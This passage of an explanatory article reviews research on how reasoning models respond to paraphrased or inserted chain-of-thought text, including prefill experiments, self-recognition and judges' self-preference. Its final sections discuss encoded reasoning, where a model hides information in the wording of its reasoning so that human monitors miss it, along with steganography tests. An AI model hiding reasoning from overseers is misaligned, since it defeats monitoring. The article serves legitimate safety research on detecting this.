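# Whether language models prefer their own reasoning style: paraphrase effects and self-recognition of generated text

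## What the question means and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them now write out their working before they give an answer, which researchers call the *chain of thought*. Because it is ordinary text, anyone with enough access to the model can change it partway through, for example by rewording or adding a step, and let the model continue from the altered version. The question is whether a model treats its own reasoning differently from the same reasoning in other words. If it does, it might be recognising what it wrote, or it might simply continue familiar wording more easily. The rewording may also have removed something useful, such as an expression of doubt that would have led to a check.

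*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives a real example of reworded reasoning. The task is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes a three-digit number 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since nine times 64 is 576 and 564 is 12 less. The model's unfinished solution starts with "Okay, so I need to solve this problem", includes a suggestion to write the number as 10a + b and another that there may be a simpler way that avoids the digits, and breaks off at "Let me see." The researchers had a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, reword the passage. The new version starts with "To solve this problem" and mentions the same 10a + b, but then uses N for the number "for simplicity".

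A *paraphrase*, here, is a rewording that aims to keep the meaning and change only vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. It doesn't always succeed. Even the pair above differs slightly in meaning, because the simpler way is a passing thought in the original and already a decision in the rewording. To test whether the wording matters, the first model can be given each version to finish many times. If it doesn't matter, the two sets of endings should be similar. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with their originals by hand to check that the meaning was preserved, and they still found that style affects reasoning models.

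This matters because researchers often edit a model's words or insert new ones, usually to learn what its reasoning does. They delete a step and see whether the answer changes, or add a sentence of doubt and see whether the model abandons a bad plan. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work of this kind assumes that if the written reasoning plays a causal role, handwritten edits to it should change behaviour predictably. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second assumption, that the model doesn't notice the edit. Safety testing relies on both assumptions, since some tests insert misbehaviour into a model's output and check whether the model continues it. If wording alone can change a model's behaviour, such tests partly measure the effect of the phrasing.

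### How a model writes, and how someone else can write for it

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "so long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

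Because sampling is random, each run on the same question gives a different chain of thought, one of many the model could have produced. In *resampling*, a researcher cuts the chain at some point and has the model generate again from there, as often as needed.

An ordinary model computes its next prediction from the text in front of it, and that text carries no separate record of who supplied each token. If a person typed in exactly the words the model was about to sample, the computation would continue as if the model had sampled them itself. A model can therefore infer authorship only from the words themselves, how well they fit what came before, or the labels and formatting around them.

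Chains of thought began as a prompting trick. The user showed the model a few worked solutions, and the model imitated them. Models now learn in training to write such chains by default. The chains tend to be chatty and often contain *doubt expressions*, short phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" that signal the previous step may be wrong.

A *prefill* is text that someone else puts in the model's turn and that the model continues as if it had written it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, presented prefilling as a convenience that lets them supply the first words of a response, for instance to force a particular format. The reworded solution in the opening example is also a prefill, but a much longer one.

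Anthropic has since blocked this on its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills the model's turn returns an error. By default, a request that changes earlier messages and then sends the model's reasoning back also returns an error. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with older models, or with *open-weight* ones, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. This skews the evidence toward those models. Napa and colleagues suspect that the closed frontier models, which they couldn't test, would be the best at spotting edits to their reasoning.

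### On-policy and off-policy text

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a system's way of choosing its next action. For a language model, the next action is the next token. Macar and colleagues call new text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it given everything before it, and *off-policy* if not. A sentence written by a person and inserted into a model's chain of thought is typically off-policy.

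Text is "on-policy" if the model would be likely to write it in that context, regardless of who actually wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked a model to describe haggis and kept the first words of its answer, "Haggis is". They then placed those words at the start of the model's reply to a different request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The model wrote the words, but they are off-policy in the new context because it would probably have chosen another food. Macar and colleagues likewise count a sentence as off-policy when they take it from another of the same model's chains. Text written by a person can also be on-policy, for example if they write "Let me check that" where the model would have written the same thing.

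The line is also blurry, because "plausibly" is a matter of degree. A paraphrase by another model probably falls somewhere in between, with sensible content in slightly unfamiliar wording.

### Perplexity

The usual way to put a number on "foreign" is *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, normalised by length. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1 \ldots w_N$:

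$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The toy case below uses invented probabilities for a four-token phrase in the model's own wording and a four-token paraphrase.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own wording | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08 | about 1.9 |
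| Paraphrase | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.004 | about 4.0 |

The model's own wording has a perplexity of about 1.9, the fourth root of 12.5 (1/0.08). The paraphrase has a perplexity of about 4.0, the fourth root of 250 (1/0.004). A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. For its own wording, the uncertainty was close to that of a choice between about two.

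One unlikely word can account for much of such a gap. If the paraphrase's third token had a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the paraphrase's perplexity would drop to about 2.8. Averaging over a chain of several thousand tokens hides these differences, so two passages with equal perplexity may still differ a lot at the tokens that matter.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. The same paragraph can have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities from two models are comparable only if both use the same vocabulary of tokens. Low perplexity doesn't prove that a model wrote a text, because human-written proverbs are highly predictable to almost any model.

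*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads probability over the candidates for the next token, whereas perplexity scores the tokens already in the text. The formula is $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, summed over the candidate tokens $v$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to $v$. If we treat the four candidates after "so long and thanks for" as the only ones, the entropy is about 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Once "all" is added, "the" gets most of the probability and the entropy falls to about 0.7. Low entropy means the model is confident, but its prediction can still be wrong.

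### Five claims hiding in one question

"Models prefer their own reasoning" can mean at least five things:

1. *Continuing.* The model goes on differently after a paraphrase than after its original words.
2. *Recognising.* The model can tell its own text from text by others.
3. *Representing.* The model's internal activity differs when it processes its own text.
4. *Judging.* The model rates its own text higher.
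5. *Reacting.* The model flags or pulls away from text that someone inserted in its turn.

"Prefer" and "self" are shorthand for measured behaviour in all of these studies. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, say that they use "self" in an empirical sense and don't claim that a model has any notion of itself. A model "prefers" a summary if it gives that summary the higher score, which doesn't imply that the model likes it.

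The five claims are easy to run together because evidence for one sounds like evidence for the rest. But each can hold alone.

If a model continues differently after its reasoning is paraphrased, that is poor evidence that it recognised the words weren't its own. Suppose a paraphrase turns "wait, let me check that sum" into "the sum is as follows", and the model goes on without checking and gets the answer wrong. The missing expression of doubt fully explains the change, even if the model never registered that the words weren't its own. Napa and colleagues found that models are mostly near chance at noticing even a full paraphrase of their reasoning so far, despite being warned that someone might have altered it.

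*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other models or people. Researchers test it by showing the model two texts and asking which is its own, or by showing it one text and asking whether it wrote that text. A model could pass every such test without favouring its own writing. For example, it could recognise its own incorrect proof and still give it a failing mark, or notice that its reasoning had been paraphrased and still reach the same answer.

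Representing needs a more careful definition than the other terms, because any two different texts produce different internal activity. The claim that a model represents its own text differently is informative only if the difference depends on whether the model wrote the text, beyond what the text says. G. and Lindsey report something like this. They found that models trained further after basic text prediction make more confident (lower-entropy) predictions while processing their own answers than while processing similar answers by other models. They also found that a different mechanism is at work when a model answers an explicit question about whether its reply was prefilled. So a difference can exist inside a model without being what the model reports when asked.

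When a model judges text, *self-preference* means rating its own output above others' output, and it counts as bias only when quality doesn't justify the rating. A strong model that scores its own correct answers above a weak model's wrong ones is grading accurately. Where bias does exist, self-recognition needn't be the cause. Panickssery and colleagues note that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. One possible route is familiarity, if the model scores low-perplexity text higher no matter who wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested length, familiarity and self-recognition as three separate explanations. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges' scores shifted with the stated author even though the text stayed identical.

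A model can react to inserted text in two ways. *Detection* means that the model, when asked, reports that earlier text in its own turn was inserted or changed. *Resistance* means that it moves away from the direction of the inserted text, whether or not it comments on the text's origin. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that picks indie games over blockbusters when nothing is inserted, and is then given the start of an answer praising blockbusters. The model shows resistance if it finishes the paragraph and then answers that its own choice would be indie games. It shows detection without resistance if it keeps praising blockbusters but, when asked afterwards, answers that the opening wasn't its own. For Claude Opus 4.5, one reaction occurred without the other in 32 to 40% of trials, depending on where the text was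 inserted.

A model can also resist inserted text without being aware of tampering. Its training may lead it to produce reasons for indie games, and those reasons may outweigh a few inserted words. If the inserted text also argues for indie games, the model has nothing to resist, so its final answer can't show whether it noticed the insertion.

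## How a model's reasoning changes when its earlier steps are paraphrased

The reworded solution about the two-digit number comes from the most direct test so far of whether models continue differently after a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed them partway through, and let the same model continue. Paraphrasing was one of seven changes they tried, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than the other six, which included false statements and gibberish. They mainly attribute this to the paraphrase removing expressions of doubt. In an appendix, they also suggest that models may prefer their own reasoning style. The evidence is mixed for the first explanation and weak for the second.

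### The experiment

The study covers nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five are *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which means their makers trained existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate text R1 wrote. The other four are Llama-Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B.

All nine models had already solved every problem in the test: 600 from maths olympiads, 231 in science and 326 in logic. The researchers chose the problems this way so that they could put any later failure down to the edit. They split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines, picked the steps nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, and threw away everything after the chosen step. Then they made one of these edits:

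- add a correct next step, written by Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a model not trained to reason at length
- have the same outside model paraphrase the whole chain so far
- scatter random characters through the last step until it is unreadable
- replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- add a wrong next step
- add an invented mathematical "fact"
- replace the last step with the start of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic, such as narwhal ecology

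Only the paraphrase touches more than the latest step. At the 90% mark it replaces nearly everything the model has written.

The model then continued each edited chain eight times, for a total of 2.9 million continuations. The main measure is *majority robustness*, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. This measure is fairly blunt, because a drop from eight correct continuations to five doesn't change the score, while a drop from five to four makes the problem count as a failure. Paraphrasing also scored lowest when counting problems with all eight continuations correct and problems with at least one correct.

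### What the edits did to accuracy

Models recover from most of these edits. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B found a passage about slavery in the middle of the two-digit problem, it wrote that the passage was off topic and went back to the number. In a separate test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B still answered 99.1% of the problems correctly after five wrong steps, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one to 46% after five.

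Some edits greatly reduce the accuracy of particular models. EXAONE-Deep-32B got only 49% of its maths answers right after an unrelated opening at the 10% mark, whereas a paraphrase at the same point barely changed its accuracy. Paraphrasing stands out because it lowers accuracy in so many of the models.

The best comparison for the paraphrase is the single correct step, since the same outside model wrote both and neither is meant to mislead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the single correct step and after a paraphrase, both at the 10% mark. These figures appear to count individual continuations rather than majorities. The last column gives the average change in chain length after a paraphrase, across all five positions.

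| Model | Maths | Science | Logic | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 → 99.5 | 98.3 → 97.3 | 99.3 → 99.7 | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 → 99.1 | 93.0 → 91.9 | 99.7 → 98.6 | −44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9 → 91.3 | 86.5 → 85.9 | 95.2 → 91.8 | +331% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 → 80.4 | 89.2 → 75.6 | 97.4 → 85.6 | +238% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 → 83.2 | 91.6 → 77.2 | 99.6 → 93.6 | −35% |
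| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 → 81.3 | 90.9 → 70.1 | 99.3 → 91.3 | −62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 → 86.3 | 89.8 → 72.5 | 95.4 → 82.0 | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 → 77.9 | 79.8 → 55.5 | 94.1 → 84.5 | −61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 → 79.1 | 78.2 → 66.7 | 64.6 → 72.8 | −37% |

The paraphrase barely changes the scores of EXAONE and QwQ, and it changes Phi-4's only in logic. The other six models lose between 6 and 24 points in maths and science. Unusually, the smallest model scores higher in logic after a paraphrase, at all five positions.

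A paraphrase does less damage the later it comes. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in maths, accuracy is 81% after a paraphrase at the 10% mark, 92% at the halfway point and 97% at the 90% mark. The late paraphrase does far less harm than the early one, even though it contains about nine times as much reworded text. The model has little left to get wrong by then, but the result does suggest that the harm arises in the reasoning the model has yet to do, and that it isn't proportional to the amount of reworded text.

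The researchers don't report what happens when a model continues from its own *unedited* chain, and it wouldn't always get back to the right answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) bases a method on this fact. The method cuts a chain partway, regenerates the rest and checks whether the same answer returns, which happens more often if the first answer was correct. A model that solved a problem once by luck may well fail it the second time, even without an edit. This probably explains why the 1.5B model gets only 65% of the logic problems right even after a correct step. So the first number in each cell is a stand-in for the true baseline.

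Garbled reasoning in the paraphrases is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The researchers told the outside model to keep every piece of information, in the original order. Besides checking by hand, they had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrases per domain with the originals. It judged the reasoning logically equivalent in 98% of cases in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. Science has the most faithful paraphrases but also the largest gap, averaging 11.6 points over the nine models, compared with 9.5 in maths and 5.0 in logic. However, GPT-5.1 looked only for equivalent reasoning steps, so a paraphrase could lose every "wait" and "hmm" and still pass.

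### The case for lost doubt

Von Recum and colleagues think those small words are what matters. They had a model classify whether each sentence expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences were classified as expressing doubt. After most edits, the share jumped and then returned to normal within about five sentences, typically because the model wrote something like "Wait, no" and went back to the problem. After a paraphrase, the share did not jump. It was 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the model wrote next.

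In their account, the outside model turns hesitant, chatty reasoning into assertive prose, and the reasoning model continues in that style. Because it then questions its steps less often, it stops earlier and misses mistakes it would otherwise have caught.

The first step is plausible, and in the two-digit example the "Hmm", the "maybe" and the "Let me see" all disappear. The percentages are less reliable. On a test set of 400 sentences, the classifier caught 99.5% of the doubtful ones but also flagged 12% of the others. At that rate, false positives could make up most of the 15.3% baseline. When the researchers grouped the flagged sentences by similarity, one of the ten largest groups consisted of plain statements about greatest common divisors. The rate after paraphrasing, 6.8%, is well below 12%, so the classifier presumably produces fewer false positives on paraphrased text, perhaps because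 it sometimes mislabels a chatty tone as doubt. Paraphrasing almost certainly makes expressions of doubt rarer, but it's hard to tell by how much.

The link from shorter chains to lower accuracy has bigger problems. Seven of the nine models do write shorter chains after a paraphrase, by 22 to 62%. But Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4 write such long ones that the average over all nine is a 28% increase, even though the paper's text describes a shortening. Phi-4's chains grow by more than 300% after every edit, and least after a paraphrase, so its result is weak evidence about paraphrasing. Llama-Nemotron is a real exception, because its chains grow by 238% after a paraphrase but only 9% after one foreign step.

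Llama-Nemotron reasons for more than three times as long but still loses 19 points of accuracy in maths at the 10% mark, while QwQ cuts its reasoning by 44% and loses about 1 point at most. Stopping too soon therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

The shortening may also be partly an artefact of how the researchers measure length. They subtract the text they inserted before comparing lengths, but they don't specify whether, for a paraphrase, this means the whole rewritten passage. If it does, a chain paraphrased at its midpoint would look about half as long even if the model behaved exactly as before.

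### Putting doubt back and taking it away

If missing doubt causes the drop, restoring some expressions of doubt should help. The researchers tested this on the logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after each edit. After a paraphrase at the 10% mark, this raised majority robustness by 3.0 points on average. The gain fell to 1.5 points at the halfway mark and 0.2 at the 90% mark. After one foreign step, adding "Wait" never raised robustness by more than 0.6 points.

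A gain of 3 points is respectable when the average gap in logic is about 5, although the two figures use different scoring. The gain also came from adding one word, which doesn't restore the doubt missing from the whole passage. But paraphrasing did the least damage in logic, and the study has no such test for maths or science. Nor is "Wait" a specific remedy for lost doubt. It helped most, by 20.5 points, after the start of an unrelated chain of thought, where the problem is a change of subject rather than lost doubt. Any prompt to look again might have the same effect.

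Other researchers have tried the reverse, removing expressions of doubt from reasoning that nobody had paraphrased. Accuracy mostly doesn't fall, as it should if those expressions mattered as much as the theory requires. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocks a model from producing "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and similar words, and reports shorter reasoning with acceptable performance. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) switches off patterns of internal activity that lead to hesitation. "Wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and responses shrank from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500, but accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks.

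Part of the conflict may come from treating all expressions of doubt as the same. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability that the model gives its answer as the chain unfolds, and finds that it tends to jump at some point. A "wait" before the jump usually revises the reasoning or explores an alternative, while one after it usually rechecks something already settled. In an example from *DoubtLess* (2026), a model listing the divisors of 56 first uses "Wait" to correct itself about 14, which is too small to count. After reaching its answer of 70, it repeatedly writes "Wait" only to confirm that it hasn't missed a divisor.

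An early paraphrase would mostly suppress useful doubt, because the model is still looking for an answer. Much of what the other methods remove could be pointless rechecking. This difference can't fully resolve the conflict, since a method that blocks every "Wait" also blocks the useful ones, but a model might still check a step without writing that it is doing so.

Another result from the study by von Recum and colleagues fits that idea. They gave the models an existing test, BIG-Bench Mistake, in which a model must find the first error in someone else's reasoning. On the logical deduction task, EXAONE, QwQ and Phi-4 found it 54 to 67% of the time, while none of the other six models got above 31%. The same three models also lead on the other four tasks (only narrowly in arithmetic), and they are the ones that paraphrasing barely affects. Models that are good at spotting errors may not need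 a hesitant tone to prompt them to check. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since there were only nine models, or both traits could come from better training.

### The first word as a switch

The first word of the chain could also explain the effect of paraphrasing, without a preference for the model's own style or a special role for individual doubt expressions. In the two-digit example, the model's own chain starts with "Okay" and the paraphrase starts with "To". For some of these models, that difference alone has large effects.

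Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied three of the R1-distilled models from the paraphrase study. These models learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which backtracks and checks itself, and by DeepSeek-V3, which goes straight from one step to the next. They picked up both ways of reasoning, but nothing in the training data explained why a particular problem called for one or the other. They ended up relying on superficial cues, above all the first word.

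To show this, the researchers forced the first word of the chain and let the model write the rest. "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, much longer responses and better results on maths benchmarks, while "To" tended to bring out the direct mode. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, the models tended to reason too directly by default, and starting with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, the models reasoned too long by default, and starting with "To" gave better answers.

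This would explain much of the paraphrase result. The paraphrase is the only edit that replaces the opening, and all five R1-distilled models do worse after it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B are the same size and both from the Qwen family, but only the distilled one does worse, which suggests that the difference comes from training. This may even explain the smallest model's better results in logic, if its usual backtracking does more harm than good there. It doesn't explain why Llama-Nemotron's reasoning gets longer.

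It is still a conjecture that the first word explains the results of the paraphrase study. Nguyen and colleagues set the first word of an otherwise empty chain, whereas a paraphrase continues with a whole passage of assertive text, whose general tone may matter more than how it begins. The conjecture also overlaps with the doubt account, because backtracking mode is full of expressions of doubt, but the two differ over what triggers the change. If the first word is the main trigger, a paraphrase that keeps "Okay" should be nearly harmless even if it contains no "wait".

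### Do models do better with their own text?

The suggestion that models prefer their own style comes from their activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. Von Recum and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the end of 600 unedited reasoning chains and 600 chains for each kind of edit. They then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to tell edited from unedited chains from these activations alone. Its accuracy reached 99.6% for paraphrases in the later layers and was clearly lower for most other edits. The researchers conclude that models represent their native reasoning differently from the same reasoning in another style.

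That is true, but it doesn't show that the model prefers its own style. The paraphrase changes the whole chain, while the other edits change one step, so the probe has far more to detect. A person could probably also tell "Okay, so… hmm… let me see" from textbook prose with few mistakes, but would be judging tone rather than authorship. Showing that authorship matters would require text in the same chatty style from a different model, which the experiment doesn't include.

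The behavioural results don't support the idea either. One correct step from an outside model does almost no harm. In the two-digit problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded to such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct", worked through an example and moved on. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that paraphrasing a single step generally disturbed the model's later activations less than deleting the step or replacing it with filler. The paper attributes this to redundancy in reasoning chains, which lets a model recover what it needs from the other steps. Paraphrasing the whole chain leaves no original steps to draw on, which could account for some of the damage.

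In a more direct test, Von Recum and colleagues made their usual edits and then had three models finish each other's reasoning chains from the 30% mark. The table shows majority robustness in percent.

| Chain finished by | Started by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Started by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
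| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Performance depends heavily on which model finishes a reasoning chain and only slightly on which model started it. The smallest model does worst when continuing its own chains, while Llama-8B does about equally well with its own and QwQ's. QwQ does best with its own, but it is also the strongest of the three, so its chains are probably the best ones to continue.

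Differences in trace quality make any single row or column hard to interpret, but comparing the diagonal with the rest of the table avoids this problem. The three diagonal cells, where a model finishes its own chain, average 86.2, and the other six average 85.8. Each model appears in the same proportion in both groups, as starter and as finisher, so differences in overall ability and overall trace quality cancel out. The remaining 0.4-point advantage for a model's own text is tiny, and with three models it could easily be noise. The main limitation is that all three may write in much the same way. Two of them learned to reason from R1's text, so swapping chains may not change the style much.

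Other experiments use two models that differ more. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Gemma-3-1B took over chains that Llama-3.1-70B had started. When it took over at the 25% mark, it reached 36% accuracy, compared with 61% when Llama finished the chains itself. The paper attributes such losses partly to mismatched styles and suggests that each model family relies on its own reasoning patterns. But Gemma had one seventieth of Llama's parameters, so it would probably have done much worse than Llama whoever wrote the opening. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds that partial chains from other models often help the model that receives them, and that longer ones help more. This is evidence against models depending strongly on their own wording.

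Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested the opposite case, keeping the model's style but changing the content. They interrupted a model's chain of reasoning with a piece of its own reasoning about a different question. The 15 open-weight models had solved all the original problems, but after the interruption they solved 75% of a shared set in maths and 59% in coding. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them on ordinary maths benchmarks, recovered only 33% of the time, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time. Familiar wording therefore doesn't ensure that a model returns to the original problem. It might even make the change of subject harder to notice, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no interruptions in an unfamiliar style.

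They also gave ten of the models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution, on problems the ten could almost never solve alone. Even with this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of the shared maths problems. It made no difference when the stronger model was the one whose output they had been trained to imitate. If a familiar style made reasoning easier to build on, they should have done better in that case. However, the problems may have been too hard for these models whatever the style of the opening steps.

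### The missing experiments

Two more kinds of paraphrase would separate the explanations. In one, the model would paraphrase its own chain, changing the words but keeping its own style. If accuracy held up, the outside model's style would explain the original drop. In the other, the outside model would paraphrase everything except expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which would stay in place. If accuracy held up then, the loss of those expressions would explain the drop. Von Recum and colleagues ran neither test. They also didn't measure the perplexity of the paraphrases, so it is unknown whether the models did worse when the wording was less predictable to them.

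The earlier study doesn't seem to have been replicated yet. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) has a similar design, tests 13 models, and includes the comparison with an unedited chain that the earlier study lacks, but none of its five kinds of edit is a paraphrase. Napa and colleagues paraphrased either one step or the whole first half of a chain. That would be a good way to separate the effect of the amount of foreign text from the effect of its style, but they were testing whether models notice the change.

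Until someone runs these experiments, researchers who paraphrase a chain of thought to test whether it contains hidden information can't be sure why accuracy drops. The paraphrase could have removed hidden information, or the model could have stopped checking its work.

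## Whether the wording of reasoning carries more than its meaning

A more worrying possibility is that a paraphrase could lower accuracy because the exact words may hold information that a human reader can't see. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, gives the example of a model that stores one bit by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, and uses that bit later. Researchers call this *encoded reasoning*. Rewording the list as prose would keep every statement but delete the bit the model needed. If models do encode reasoning this way, people who read a chain of thought to catch misbehaviour could miss the relevant reasoning.

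Models don't seem to be good at hiding reasoning in the wording of their text, at least when asked to. *NEST* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three other models to answer a cover question while secretly solving a second problem, using an acrostic across the sentences to carry the hidden work. No model succeeded more than 11% of the time on any type of problem, and most of the scores were zero. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models learn hidden reasoning less easily than they learn to hide a message they already know or to reason in a code that looks odd to any reader. But a code could develop gradually in training without anyone asking for it, so researchers look for signs of one in models' ordinary reasoning.

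### The original paraphrase test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the paraphrase test for this purpose in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If accuracy stays the same after the reasoning is reworded, the benefit of reasoning came from its meaning, whereas accuracy should drop if some of the benefit came from a code in the phrasing.

Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of a chain of reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The original model continued from each reworded version and gave an answer. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, so it was unlikely to add anything that would help answer it. They reworded only the beginnings because a complete chain almost always contains its answer, which the original model could copy.

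When the reasoning was paraphrased, accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all of the eight multiple-choice tasks. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the accuracy gains from reasoning were unlikely to come from information in its phrasing.

That conclusion was reasonable for the chatbot tested, but it is weak evidence about today's reasoning models. The chatbot's chains of reasoning averaged four sentences, which leaves little room for a code in the wording. On most tasks, reasoning also improved accuracy too little to need much explanation. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but the gain was under five points on six other tasks, and accuracy fell on the eighth.

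Paraphrasing also won't lower accuracy if the model doesn't use its chain of thought. On three of the eight tasks, having a chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, so rewording it could hardly affect accuracy. Newer models have this problem too. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which deleting half of the reasoning barely hurt performance. A paraphrase test therefore needs a second test that shows the model uses its reasoning at all.

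In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues mention that a careful tone might prompt a model to imitate a more careful reasoner, even if the stated reasoning isn't how the model gets its answer. They didn't pursue this idea because earlier work had found evidence against it. The idea is similar to the lost-doubt explanation that von Recum and colleagues later proposed for reasoning models.

### A score for dependence on wording

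Accuracy registers a change only when the answer flips. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use a finer measure, which they call *paraphrasability*. The model writes a chain and an answer as usual, and GPT-4o-mini then rewords the chain at about the same length. The researchers compute the probability that the model gives to its original answer after its own chain ($p_{\text{orig}}$) and after the reworded one ($p_{\text{para}}$):

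$$\text{Para} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}$$

A score of 0 means that the rewording made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as the original answer becomes impossible. If the probability falls from 90% to 80%, the score is about −0.36. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities' logarithms, so it is very sensitive when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 98% gives about −0.33, as does a fall from 90% to 81%.

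To check that the score detects a real code, Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, to use one. They trained on 5,000 chains per task, in which words from a fixed codebook replaced the numbers and key terms. In a task about finding the largest island in a grid, 1 became "minnow", 2 became "salmon" and a row became a "latitude-band". They chose tasks that another small model rarely solved without reasoning and nearly always solved with it, so a model would probably need its chain. As training went on, the coded models' scores moved away from the original model's in the expected direction, although the difference later shrank on the island task.

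The effect is small. With different paraphrasing models and instructions, the coded models' average score was between −0.02 and −0.05, and the standard deviation was larger in magnitude than the average each time. For an answer that starts at 90%, a score of −0.05 means a fall to about 89%. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini, which was told to preserve the meaning, left many of the code words in place. The code is also easy to notice, because minnows are out of place in a grid problem, so these models don't test the harder case of a code in normal-looking text.

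Still, the score has an advantage over tests in which the model continues from a paraphrase. The model has to answer immediately, so it can't go wrong by skipping checks it would otherwise have made, and it should matter much less if the paraphrase drops expressions of doubt. But a complete chain often contains its answer, and a good paraphrase repeats it, which is a problem that Lanham and colleagues avoided.

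Unfamiliar text also remains a problem. Liu and colleagues warn that some interventions, such as deleting the reasoning chain or replacing it with random text, may inflate scores simply because the resulting format differs from those the model saw in training. A paraphrase could have a milder version of the same effect.

### Training a model on paraphrases

One way around this is to make the new wording familiar to the model. Roger, who works at Anthropic, had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct maths solutions by an early version of the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained the *base model* of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had only learned to predict text, on the paraphrases. For comparison, he separately trained the same base model on the original solutions.

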